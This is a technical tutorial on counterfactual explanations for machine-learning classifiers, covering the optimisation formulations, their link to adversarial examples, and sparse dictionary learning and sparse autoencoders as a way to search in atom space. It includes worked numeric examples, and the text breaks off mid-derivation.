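# Counterfactual explanations from sparse dictionary learning

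## Counterfactual explanations and why the nearest one can mislead

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a single prediction of a machine-learning model by describing a changed input, called the counterfactual, for which the model predicts something else. The user chooses the prediction they want, and a search procedure looks for a version of the input that receives it.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to automated decisions, using the example of a refused loan. The applicant earned £30,000 a year and would have received the loan if she had earned £45,000. Without knowing how the model works, she can use this to understand why the bank refused her, contest the refusal (if the income on file is wrong, for example), or work out what to change before she applies again.

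For a handwritten digit, the counterfactual is another image. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a postal service that reads digits from 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images and pays for every misdelivered letter. In one example, the counterfactual shows that the classifier separates fives from sixes largely by the line at the lower left. An engineer would use this explanation to judge the classifier, whereas the loan applicant uses hers to decide what to do. The result is reassuring, since a person would look at the same stroke. But Freiesleben also shows a zero with stray dots around it that a classifier reads as a five. Much the same kind of search can produce either image, though only the lower-left stroke looks like a reason for classifying a digit one way or the other.

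### Two ways of posing the search

Wachter and colleagues treat the request as an optimisation problem, a search for the input with the lowest total penalty. In the notation of Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, the problem is

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell\big(h(x'),\, y'\big) + C \cdot \theta(x', x)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, written as a list of numbers, such as an applicant's income and age or the brightness of every pixel in an image. The candidate counterfactual is $x'$, the model is $h$, and the requested prediction is $y'$. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output for $x'$ moves away from $y'$, and the distance $\theta$ grows as $x'$ moves away from $x$. The positive number $C$ is the weight on distance.

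The 2017 paper weights the prediction error instead of the distance. Wachter and colleagues minimise $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where $f$ is the model and $d$ the distance, and raise $\lambda$ until the prediction is close enough to the target. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the form above with $C = 1/\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ has the same effect as lowering $C$. Software may follow either convention, so it helps to check which one is in use. If $C$ is too large, the minimum lies so close to the original input that the prediction does not change.

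The constrained form removes that danger by making the requested prediction a condition:

$$\min_{x'} \; \theta(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = y'$$

Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, prefer this form whenever they can access the model's internals, because for many standard models it leads to a convex problem. In a convex problem, any point that no small step can improve is a best solution overall, and standard solvers can find such a point efficiently.

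The simplest case is a two-class linear classifier. It multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. If the classes carry the labels $+1$ and $-1$, the weights are $w$ and the constant is $w_0$, the condition becomes $y'(w^\top x' + w_0) > 0$, so $x'$ has to lie on the requested side of a flat boundary. The 2019 survey by Artelt and Hammer shows that the search is then a linear program if $\theta$ is the sum of the absolute changes (the Manhattan distance, with or without weights), and a convex quadratic program if $\theta$ is the Euclidean distance. Solvers for both kinds of program can guarantee that they find the nearest counterfactual, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks in general. For their neural networks, Wachter and colleagues started the search from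 several random points and kept the best result.

The choice of distance affects which counterfactual is nearest, and the nearest one can be unrealistic. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would have given each student an average predicted grade. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search using squared Euclidean distance changed race to −1, although the data set codes it as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search raised the grade-point average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and moved the exam score by about two points. Unscaled distance counts a one-point change in either measure equally, even though exam scores range more widely than grade averages.

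To fix this, they divided each feature's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how far the feature's values typically lie from their median, and added up the results. The counterfactual for the same student then kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9. They still had to restrict race to its two allowed values, because the unrestricted search returned 0.1.

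### Valid, close, plausible, faithful

A counterfactual is valid if the model being explained gives it the requested prediction. Checking this takes one run of the model, and is worth doing because a search that minimises a weighted sum may stop before it reaches that prediction.

A counterfactual $x'$ is close to $x$ if the change between them is small under the chosen distance. Closeness makes advice easy to follow, and it also keeps out irrelevant changes that a reader could mistake for causes. Freiesleben imagines two loan counterfactuals that are identical except that the more distant one also changes the applicant's gender, which has no influence on the model in this case. An applicant who receives that one will wrongly conclude that gender was a cause of the refusal.

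A plausible counterfactual is one that is likely under the distribution of real data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) illustrates the conflict between plausibility and closeness with two paths from one point across the classifier's boundary. Both paths end at valid counterfactuals, but the shorter one ends in a region without training data, while the longer one stays among the data. The true distribution is unknown, so methods use substitutes for it. The software paper *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023) lists the distance to the nearest training examples and the error with which a network trained on the data reconstructs the point. A person's judgment of whether an image is realistic can differ from either measure.

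Fidelity is how well an explanation reflects what the model responds to. Validity is only weak evidence of fidelity, so fidelity has to be tested separately. A valid counterfactual shows that the whole change flips the prediction, but not which part of the change caused the flip. Verma and colleagues describe a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow behind the dog. Suppose a method explains a correct "husky" prediction from such a classifier by generating a convincing wolf with a longer muzzle, standing in snow. The image is valid and plausible, but most viewers will attribute the new prediction to the muzzle, even if the snow caused it.

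Wachter and colleagues point out that, in cases like loan decisions and with the distances they consider, a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the decision depends on.

These properties can conflict, so a method that scores well on one may score worse on another as a result. Dandl and colleagues note that a point very close to the original tends to keep a similar prediction, which makes it less likely to be valid. For images, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also requires that the change not be too subtle, although closeness alone would favour subtle changes, and that each counterfactual ideally alter a single concept.

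### Two meanings of "sparse"

That last demand is usually called sparsity, a confusing term because two literatures use it differently. In work on counterfactuals, it mostly means that few input features change. *FCx* (2026) defines it as the number of features whose values differ between $x$ and $x'$, and searches for an $x'$ that keeps this number small. For example, "raise your income" is sparser than "raise your income, close a credit card and move house".

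Dictionary learning represents each input as a weighted sum of building blocks called atoms, and the representation is sparse when it uses only a few of them. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses sparsity in this sense. Its method, DictXAI, approximates an input as a sparse combination of atoms and then attributes the prediction to those atoms, without using counterfactuals. A counterfactual can be sparse in a second sense, if it changes only a few of the weights. Sparsity in the first sense doesn't guarantee sparsity in the second. For example, an image rebuilt from five atoms can have a counterfactual that changes all five weights and adds ten more atoms.

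An edit that changes only a few atoms can change many pixels. An atom for the loop of a nine covers dozens of pixels, so changing its coefficient changes them all. Counting changed pixels would penalise this edit, even though a person would find it the simplest to describe.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) accordingly measures sparsity away from the pixels. It takes the representations of the original and the counterfactual (the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes from the two images) and scores their difference $\Delta$ by

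$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert\Delta\rVert_1 / \lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries, $\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$ the sum of their absolute values and $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ their Euclidean length. If a single entry changes, the ratio of the two lengths is 1 and so is the score. If all entries change by the same amount, the ratio is $\sqrt{d}$ and the score is 0. A high score means a concise change only if the individual entries stand for something a person would call one feature, and the formula cannot establish that.

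### Why the nearest image looks like an attack

Adversarial examples are inputs altered so slightly that a person may not notice, yet the classifier switches to a wrong prediction. The usual way to find one is to minimise the distance to the original input subject to a different prediction, which is the same constrained problem as above. Wachter and colleagues called such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) warn that standard gradient-based searches on images are still prone to return imperceptible changes.

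The nearest counterfactual can look identical to the original image because many tiny changes, each in the direction to which the model is sensitive, add up. Suppose a linear classifier has weights that are all of size 0.01, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and an image scores 2 points on the wrong side of the boundary. The nearest counterfactual changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. For a small digit with 784 pixels, each change must be about 0.26, a quarter of the way from black to white, which anyone would see. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so each change is only about 0.001, a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Real networks are not linear, and their weights do not stay the same size as images grow, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

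Freiesleben gives a more general explanation. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart. A point that is close to a given image but receives another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's output is unreliable for such points. The same search more often returns something sensible for a loan application because it has few features and simpler dependencies between them.

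Researchers disagree about how closely counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues proposed two differences: attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which spread small changes over many variables, and the resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, find neither difference sufficient. They point to experiments in which changing a single pixel was enough, for most images tested, to push a network into at least one wrong class. Such a change is as sparse as possible but doesn't explain the decision. They also note that some adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed, which makes it hard to argue that such images couldn't occur in the real world. In their view, the difference lies in what the changed numbers mean to a person, who might give income as a reason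 for a decision but not the redness of one pixel.

Freiesleben answers that meaning cannot be the defining difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, since adversarial examples exist for loan forms too. An applicant who gets a loan by falsely reporting two extra pets has fooled the model through a readable feature. Freiesleben holds that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be, so a classifier that never erred would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. This seems right as a definition, but it gives little help to an engineer who receives a counterfactual that is only invisible noise. Browne and Swift diagnose that practical problem better. A pixel is a poor unit for an explanation because the things people see in a picture are each spread over many pixels, and over different pixels whenever the object moves. Penalising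 the number of changed pixels does not help because, as Goldwasser and Hooker remark, it would rule out a change in lighting, which alters every pixel but is easy to describe.

Keeping the search near real data does not rule out adversarial examples either. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) observes that researchers who study attacks also restrict their searches to realistic inputs, to find adversarial examples that look natural.

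The noise may also reflect what the model actually uses to classify. Freiesleben reviews several competing accounts of adversarial examples, including one by Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers learn patterns that predict the class in the training data but that people do not use. If this is true of a given classifier, the invisible change has high fidelity, and an explanation in terms of strokes and loops leaves out part of what the model responds to. A method that produces only readable changes can hide this dependence completely.

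### Changing amounts of atoms instead of pixels

The remedy considered here is to change the units used to describe an input. An algorithm first learns a dictionary from data. The dictionary is a set of atoms, each the same size as an input. For digits, an atom is a small image, perhaps of a stroke or a smudged whole numeral. Each input then has a code, which lists how much of each atom is used to rebuild it and is mostly zeros. The input $x$ is approximated as $x \approx Pz + b$, where the columns of the matrix $P$ are the atoms, $z$ is the code and $b$ is a fixed base image to which the atoms are added. The residual is whatever part of the input this sum fails to reproduce.

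The search for a counterfactual now adjusts the amounts in $z$. With 50 atoms, it adjusts 50 amounts rather than 784 pixels, and the counterfactual is the image rebuilt from them. The search mostly can't produce the finely tuned noise from the arithmetic above, because few sums of strokes look like it. Artelt and Hammer, who introduced this method in a 2021 paper, found that the target digit was often clearly recognisable in the results, though they stress that they looked at only a few samples.

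Other methods also search outside pixel space. Goldwasser and Hooker search among the 64 numbers that a generative network uses to represent a digit, and turn a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong. A sparse dictionary also itemises the change, showing how much of each atom was added or removed. This is useful only if the atoms are meaningful, which the learning procedure does not guarantee.

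Atoms made of pixels are too crude for photographs, but a dictionary can instead be learned from the representations inside a modern image classifier. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an encoder turns the image into a representation vector and a linear classifier turns that vector into class probabilities. Browne and Swift had earlier illustrated an explanation at this level with an invented network in which one hidden unit responds to hubcaps. If that unit's value had been 0.87 instead of 0.32, the network would have labelled the "building" a "car". They doubted that such units could be found reliably, and cited one that responded to cats, foxes and cars alike. A learned dictionary doesn't have to rely on single units, since each atom can combine many of them. However, a second model, the decoder, then has to turn the edited representation back into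 an image, and it adds its own errors.

In practice the work runs in this order:

1. Learn a dictionary from data that resemble the inputs to be explained, either in the inputs themselves or in a network's representations of them.
2. Encode the input, measure the residual, and check that the model predicts the same for the rebuilt input as for the original.
3. Choose the requested prediction and search for a small change to the code that obtains it.
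4. Keep the search where real data lie, and rebuild the counterfactual, with a decoder if the edit was made in a representation.
5. Run the model on the finished counterfactual to confirm that it is valid.
6. Find out what the changed atoms stand for before giving them names.
7. Test whether the model responds to the change that the explanation names, or to something that came along with it.

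## Learning the dictionary and encoding the input

The dictionary limits every later explanation, because the search can add and remove only what the atoms contain. A learning algorithm takes $n$ training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and looks for atoms that rebuild all of them from short codes:

$$\min_{P,\,z_1,\dots,z_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert x_i - b - P z_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z_i \rVert_1 \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p_j \rVert_2 \le 1 \text{ for every atom } p_j$$

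Here $z_i$ is the code of example $i$, and the base $b$ is usually the average of the training data. The first term of the objective is half the squared length of the residual. The second is the L1 norm of the code (the sum of its absolute values) times a penalty strength $\lambda$. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) uses the same objective without a base.

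The L1 norm produces exact zeros because the penalty rises by $\lambda$ for each unit of an atom, however little of the atom the code uses. An atom stays at zero unless a small amount of it would reduce the first term by more than $\lambda$ per unit. Counting the non-zero entries would be a more direct penalty, but finding the best code would then be a combinatorial problem that no known algorithm solves efficiently in general. Mairal and colleagues add that the L1 norm has behaved better in practice when the dictionary has to be learned too.

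Without the limit on the length of the atoms, the penalty would be meaningless. An algorithm could double every atom and halve every code, which would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt examples, and it could repeat this indefinitely.

### Alternating between codes and atoms

The objective is not convex in the atoms and codes together, since it multiplies one by the other. It is convex in either of them when the other stays fixed, so most algorithms alternate. They start from a rough dictionary, often a random selection of training examples, and repeat two steps:

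1. Keep the atoms fixed and solve for the code of each example separately.
2. Keep the codes fixed and change the atoms to reduce the total squared error.

If both steps are solved properly, neither can raise the objective, so its value settles, though not necessarily at the best solution. Mairal and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that their version approaches a stationary point, where no small change of the atoms gives a first-order improvement. They note that no known algorithm guarantees the global optimum. On image patches, their runs from different starting dictionaries ended with very similar objective values. Dictionaries with similar values can still have different atoms, which matters when someone wants to name the atoms.

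### Solving for the code

With the atoms fixed, the problem for a single input is the lasso, a least-squares fit with an L1 penalty. In a small example, the atoms are $p_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ and $p_2 = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)$, the input is $x = (1.2, 1.6, 0.3, 0.4)$, the base is zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. The atoms are orthonormal because each has length 1 and their inner product is 0, so each atom's coefficient can be computed separately. It is the inner product of the atom with the input, moved towards zero by $\lambda$ but not past zero. This operation is called soft thresholding.

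The inner products are $0.6 \cdot 1.2 + 0.8 \cdot 1.6 = 2$ for $p_1$ and $0.6 \cdot 0.3 + 0.8 \cdot 0.4 = 0.5$ for $p_2$, and shrinking each by 0.1 gives the code $(1.9, 0.4)$. This code rebuilds the input as $(1.14, 1.52, 0.24, 0.32)$, leaving a residual of $(0.06, 0.08, 0.06, 0.08)$. The residual comes from the penalty, since the same atoms rebuild $x$ exactly with the code $(2, 0.5)$. That code has an objective value of 0.25, all from the penalty, while the shrunken code has 0.01 of error and 0.23 of penalty, for a total of 0.24.

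Refitting corrects the shrinkage. It keeps the atoms that the lasso selected, drops the penalty and solves an ordinary least-squares problem for their amounts, which here gives $(2, 0.5)$. This is worth doing before a counterfactual search, because the shrinkage makes the rebuilt input fainter before the search has changed anything, and it reduces weaker atoms proportionally more (5% for $p_1$ and 20% for $p_2$). Refitting cannot restore an atom that the lasso has dropped. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the code would be $(1.4, 0)$ and refitting would give $(2, 0)$, so the rebuilt input would still be missing its second half.

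Learned atoms usually overlap, so their amounts depend on each other. If $A$ is the set of active atoms, $P_A$ the matrix of those atoms and $s$ the vector of signs of their amounts, the lasso solution satisfies

$$z_A = (P_A^\top P_A)^{-1} \big( P_A^\top (x - b) - \lambda s \big)$$

provided that the inverse exists. Take two atoms of length 1 whose inner product is 0.5, and an input made of 2 units of one and 1 unit of the other. The inner products of the atoms with the input are 2.5 and 2, because each atom also picks up part of its neighbour. The formula corrects for the overlap and gives $(1.93, 0.93)$ at $\lambda = 0.1$, close to the true amounts.

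The formula does not identify the active atoms, and the algorithms differ in how they find them. Coordinate descent updates one amount at a time by soft thresholding. Mairal and colleagues found it very efficient when the atoms overlap little but much slower on learned dictionaries, whose atoms are generally highly correlated. They instead use LARS, which starts with a penalty so strong that the code is all zeros and follows the solution as the penalty weakens, so a user can see the order in which atoms enter. FISTA updates all amounts at once, which suits graphics processors and large batches. It takes a step that reduces the squared error, applies soft thresholding, and uses momentum from earlier steps to speed up convergence.

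Matching pursuit is a greedy alternative. It picks the atom with the largest inner product with the current residual, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats until it has used a set number of atoms. This gives direct control over sparsity, but overlapping atoms distort the amounts. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that if the amounts are never revised, the amount for the first atom picked includes part of the other atom's contribution. In the example with overlapping atoms, matching pursuit would assign 2.5 to the first atom picked and 0.75 to the other. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the selected amounts after every pick and would end at the correct $(2, 1)$, though it still cannot discard an atom picked by mistake.

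The lasso followed by a refit seems the safer default for explanations, because its solution is unique under mild conditions and does not depend on the order in which an algorithm processes the atoms.

### Updating the atoms

With the codes fixed, Mairal and colleagues update one atom at a time. Written in terms of the residuals, their rule is

$$u_j = p_j + \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}\, r_i}{\sum_i z_{ij}^2}, \qquad p_j \leftarrow \frac{u_j}{\max(\lVert u_j \rVert_2,\, 1)}$$

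where $z_{ij}$ is the amount of atom $j$ in example $i$ and $r_i$ is the current residual of that example. The atom moves towards whatever is left over in the examples that use it, and examples that use more of it count for more. If the result is longer than 1, the rule scales it back to length 1. The residuals change after every update, so the next atom has to work with fresh ones.

This procedure can separate only things that vary separately in the training data. Suppose every training example contained $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the same proportion of four to one, as $x$ does. A single atom of length 1 pointing in the direction of $x$ could then replace both, and the lasso objective for $x$ would fall from 0.24 to 0.20. Similarly, if nearly every wolf in a set of photographs stands in snow, one atom may well contain both the wolf and the snow. The code then has a single entry for both, so changing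 that entry changes the wolf and the snow together.

K-SVD, an older and widely used algorithm, updates each atom together with its amounts. It limits the number of atoms per example instead of using an L1 penalty, and usually finds the codes by orthogonal matching pursuit. To update an atom, it takes the examples that use that atom and subtracts the other atoms' contributions from them. A singular value decomposition of the remainders then gives the new atom, which is the single direction that best approximates them, and a new amount for each of these examples. The other examples still don't use the atom, so the codes stay sparse. If each example can use only one atom, in the amount 1, the method reduces to k-means clustering, and the atoms are cluster averages. K-SVD has to be modified for non-negative codes, because the decomposition can return amounts of both signs.

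K-SVD and simple alternation go through the whole training set before each round of atom updates. The online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues draws a small batch, encodes it with the current atoms, adds the result to two running totals, $\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ and $\sum_i x_i z_i^\top$, and updates the atoms from those totals. The size of the totals depends on the number of atoms and dimensions but not on the number of examples. In tests with a million training patches, the online algorithm reached a lower objective on unseen patches than the full-pass version did in the same time. It learned 256 atoms from about seven million colour patches of a single photograph in around eight minutes on an eight-core machine from 2009. Computing time is therefore rarely the obstacle to learning a dictionary of pixels.

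### Choosing the size, the penalty and the constraints

A dictionary can have fewer or more atoms than the data has dimensions. Artelt and Hammer learned 10 atoms for a set of small digit images, far fewer than the number of pixels. Such a dictionary spans only a small subspace of the image space, which excludes most noise but leaves fine detail in the residual. Mairal and colleagues learned 256 atoms for patches of 64 pixels in their work on processing natural images. An overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than dimensions, can include more specialised atoms and represent each patch with fewer of them.

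An overcomplete dictionary in pixel space normally spans every possible image, including all the adversarial noise that the counterfactual method was supposed to exclude. Only the penalty and the constraints on the code then make the search less likely to build that noise out of many atoms. The case for a small dictionary is therefore stronger for counterfactuals than the literature on image restoration would suggest.

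A representation inside a neural network may have a few thousand entries but encode many more concepts than that, which is called superposition. Giving each concept its own atom then requires a dictionary with more atoms than the representation has entries. With such a dictionary, infinitely many codes rebuild the same representation exactly, and only sparsity singles one out. Two codes with at most $k$ atoms each can differ in at most $2k$ entries, so if every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent, two different codes this sparse can never give the same representation. Checking this condition for a large dictionary is usually infeasible.

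No formula links the penalty strength $\lambda$ to the number of atoms in a code. Mairal and colleagues scaled each patch to length 1 and set $\lambda$ to 1.2 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. About 10 atoms were then active for their smallest patches and about 40 for the larger ones. A user with data scaled in the same way could start with this setting and then try a range. A stronger penalty gives codes with fewer active atoms, which are easier to read, but leaves larger residuals.

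Another option is to fix the maximum error and find the code with the smallest L1 norm that stays within it. This is useful for explanations because complicated inputs receive more atoms and no input exceeds the permitted error. For one input and a fixed dictionary, a suitable $\lambda$ gives the same code. The two formulations are not equivalent for learning the dictionary, however, because the matching $\lambda$ differs from input to input.

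Artelt and Hammer require the amounts to be non-negative. This makes a code easier to read, since "minus 0.7 of a loop" has no obvious meaning, unlike "0.7 of a loop". LARS can handle the constraint, but atoms can still cancel each other if they contain negative pixels. Rebuilding the same inputs can also take up to twice as many atoms, because an atom that was used with both signs must be replaced by two, one the negative of the other.

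Artelt and Hammer also consider non-negative amounts that sum to one, which makes every rebuilt input a weighted average of the atoms (plus the base). If all such averages are plausible, so is every counterfactual that obeys the constraint, but this is a strong assumption. The constraint also fixes the L1 norm of every code at 1, so the penalty becomes a constant and no longer favours sparse codes. In addition, an average of atoms of length 1 can't be longer than 1. In the example above, $x$ has a length of about 2.06, and the best code under the constraint is $(1, 0)$, which loses half of the first part of the input and all of the second. Since the constraint already prevents the codes from shrinking, the limit on the length of the atoms can be dropped or set to the scale of the data.

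The last choice is between one dictionary per class and one for all classes. A shared dictionary is the better default because it describes the input and the counterfactual with the same atoms. Atoms learned only from fours will usually rebuild fours with a smaller residual than the same number of general atoms, but a counterfactual has to cross into another class, and these atoms may not build a nine well. Encoding the four with a dictionary of nines is worse, because the encoding itself makes the input look more like a nine and may change the prediction before the search begins. The training set for a shared dictionary should contain enough examples of every class involved, since the objective adds up errors over examples and a rare class contributes little to it.

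### Principal components, non-negative factors and sparse autoencoders

Several other methods also write an input as a weighted sum of learned directions.

| Method | Atoms | Code | Computing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | At right angles to each other | Dense, both signs | One projection |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Non-negative | Non-negative, often sparse | A constrained fit for each input |
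| Sparse dictionary learning | Limited length, may overlap | Sparse | An optimisation for each input |
| Sparse autoencoder | Decoder weights, may overlap | Sparse | One pass through an encoder |

Artelt and Hammer mention principal components as one way to obtain the matrix $P$. For a given number of directions, no other choice gives a smaller squared error on the training data, and the result is practically the same on every run. However, principal components are hard to interpret. When Mairal and colleagues displayed the features that several methods learned from face images and from patches of natural photographs, the principal components spread across the whole image in both cases. Non-negative factorisation gave more localised features on faces, but only the sparse methods did so on natural patches. They judged this by eye, though it fits what one would expect from the constraints.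 Editing one principal component changes pixels all over the image, so a person will struggle to say what the edit did. That may not matter if the aim is only to keep the search in a sensible region and nobody needs to name the components.

The sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for the representations inside large networks. It computes the code in one pass,

$$z = \sigma\big(W^\top (x - b) + c\big)$$

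and rebuilds the input as $Pz + b$. Here $x$ is the representation, $W$ and $c$ are the encoder's weights and offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets many entries to zero. ReLU removes negative values, JumpReLU removes values below a learned threshold, and Top-K keeps only the $k$ largest. Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms together to reduce the reconstruction error, with sparsity coming either from a penalty or from $\sigma$ itself. It is therefore a form of dictionary learning in which a fixed function replaces the optimisation for each input.

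This makes encoding very fast, but the encoder computes the amounts of all atoms at the same time, with no later step in which using one atom could lower the amount of another. For the two overlapping atoms discussed earlier, an encoder that used the atoms themselves as its weights would start from the inner products 2.5 and 2, although the true amounts are 2 and 1. Offsets and freely trained weights can compensate for overlaps that are common in the training data, but not necessarily for new combinations of atoms.

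### Where sparse autoencoders go wrong

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether this shortcut is the main problem. They generated data whose true atoms and codes they knew. Each input had a few active amounts (10 in most experiments), each between 0 and 1, and a random matrix mixed them into a vector with fewer entries than there were atoms. In the training data, one atom appeared only with atoms from one half of the dictionary. A second test set paired it with atoms from the other half to show what happens with new combinations.

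They compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder with classical dictionary learning, which alternated FISTA coding with updates of the atoms. They used FISTA with the true atoms as an upper bound. The main score was the average correlation between the true and recovered amounts, after matching each true atom to a learned one. They also trained a simple classifier on each method's codes to predict whether the chosen atom's amount was above 0.5.

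FISTA with the true atoms reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on new combinations at every dictionary size, from 50 to 10,000 atoms, so the codes could be recovered. With 100 atoms, classical dictionary learning raised its correlation score from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to about 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and Top-K autoencoders levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with far more data, and JumpReLU got worse.

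To test whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, they kept each trained autoencoder's atoms and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This mostly failed to repair the codes, which suggests that the encoder was not the main fault. Scores stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either coding method, whereas classical dictionary learning, which learned its own atoms, scored about 0.75 to 0.95. The autoencoders' atoms had the correct length but pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 atoms, tuning FISTA's penalty raised the score for some autoencoders from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the 0.95 that FISTA reached with the true atoms.

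The evidence that the dictionary is at fault is strong for ReLU and JumpReLU but weaker for Top-K. In the experiments with 100 atoms, Top-K's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones (1 is a perfect match), and FISTA scored 0.87 using those atoms. That is about twice what the Top-K encoder scored in the experiment on training-set size, which suggests that the encoder was the weaker part. The paper is inconsistent about larger dictionaries. Top-K's similarity stays above 0.9 at every size according to one figure caption, but its advantage vanishes according to the text.

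Classical dictionary learning did not solve the problem at scale either. With 5,000 atoms, the average similarity of its atoms to the true ones was only about 0.25, and with 10,000 atoms its correlation score fell to about 0.3. At this size, a list of active atoms can be misleading. Inputs had 10 truly active atoms, but the ReLU autoencoder activated around 120, of which about one was correct. Top-K activated the right number of atoms, but nearly all of them were wrong.

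The differences are much smaller on real data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues encoded representations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained classifiers on the codes for eight text-classification tasks. On Gemma, codes from classical dictionary learning gave an average accuracy of 95.8%, against 94.6% for a Top-K autoencoder and 95.6% for the unprocessed representations. On Pythia, all three results were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The results show that coding each input separately is practical with 16,384 atoms. They give little evidence about whether the atoms are right, because nobody knows the true atoms of these models and the tests did not deliberately include new combinations.

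The synthetic data are also simpler than any real representation, with random atoms and exactly linear mixing. The result still matters for counterfactuals, because changing the amount of an atom that points in the wrong direction changes a mixture of several concepts. Replacing a fast encoder with a careful one cannot repair that. At moderate sizes, the dictionary can be improved with little computation by using the autoencoder's atoms as the starting point for classical dictionary learning. In the experiment with 100 atoms, starting from Top-K's atoms raised the score from 0.87 to 0.94 in 5 rounds, while a random start needed about 50 rounds to get that far.

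### Checks before the search

The dictionary should pass some tests on held-out examples before anyone uses it to search for counterfactuals. The simplest test is the reconstruction error, for instance the squared length of the residual divided by the squared length of the input after subtracting the base. For the shrunken code in the worked example, this is $0.02 / 4.25$, or about 0.5%. An average over all examples can hide a class that the atoms describe badly, so it is better to compute the error for each class and look at the worst cases. For images, the residual is also an image, and a recognisable stroke in it means that the dictionary lacks an atom for that stroke. If there are fewer atoms than dimensions, comparing the error with that of the same number of principal components shows roughly how much sparsity increases the error. A small error is necessary but does not show that the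 atoms are the right ones, because very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data.

The next step is to count how often each atom is active. Mairal and colleagues note that every dictionary learning method sometimes leaves atoms that are never or rarely used, typically after a poor initialization, and that the common remedy is to replace them with random training examples and continue learning. An atom active in only one or two examples may be a copy of one of them. An atom active in almost every input is probably part of the common background and could move into the base.

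For explanations, the most important check is that encoding the input does not change the classifier's prediction. The reconstruction error treats all directions alike, but a classifier may be very sensitive to a direction that contributes almost nothing to the error. Suppose a classifier adds up the four entries of the input and predicts "yes" if the total is above 3.4. The input $x = (1.2, 1.6, 0.3, 0.4)$ has a total of 3.5, so the prediction is "yes". Rebuilt from the shrunken code, it has a total of 3.22, so the prediction becomes "no", although the relative error is only 0.5%. A counterfactual search for a "no" starting from this reconstruction would stop at once and report that no change was needed. With the refitted code, the total is 3.5 again and the prediction is "yes".

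The check is to encode held-out examples, rebuild them, and record how often the predicted class changes and how much the predicted probability moves. If many predictions change, the first remedy to try is refitting, then a weaker penalty and more atoms. If only a few change, those inputs should be set aside, because an explanation that starts from a rebuilt input with a different prediction would not be faithful to the decision the user asked about.

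## Searching for a counterfactual by changing the code

Once an input has a code that rebuilds it well, the search for a counterfactual can start from that code. In their 2021 paper, Artelt and Hammer present this search as one case of a general scheme. They do not look for the changed input directly. They look for a vector of changes $\delta$, and a fixed function $f$ turns those changes into a changed input:

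$$\min_{\delta} \; \theta(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\big(f(\delta; x)\big) = y'$$

The penalty $\theta$ now measures the size of the changes. If $f(\delta; x) = x + \delta$, the changes apply to pixels and the problem is the ordinary constrained search. The dictionary method uses

$$f(\delta; x) = P(z + \delta) + b$$

where $z$ is the code of the original input. Each entry of $\delta$ is the amount of one atom that the search adds, or removes if the entry is negative. The same paper also proposes $f(\delta; x) = x + \tilde\Sigma\delta$ for tabular data, where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix of the features, so that a change to one feature carries over to the features correlated with it.

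The encoder runs only once, before the search begins, so $z$ stays fixed during the search and only $\delta$ varies, however complicated the encoder is.

### Why the search stays convex

For a two-class linear classifier, the counterfactual needs a score $w^\top x' + w_0$ of at least zero (if the requested class is the positive one). Replacing $x'$ with the rebuilt input gives

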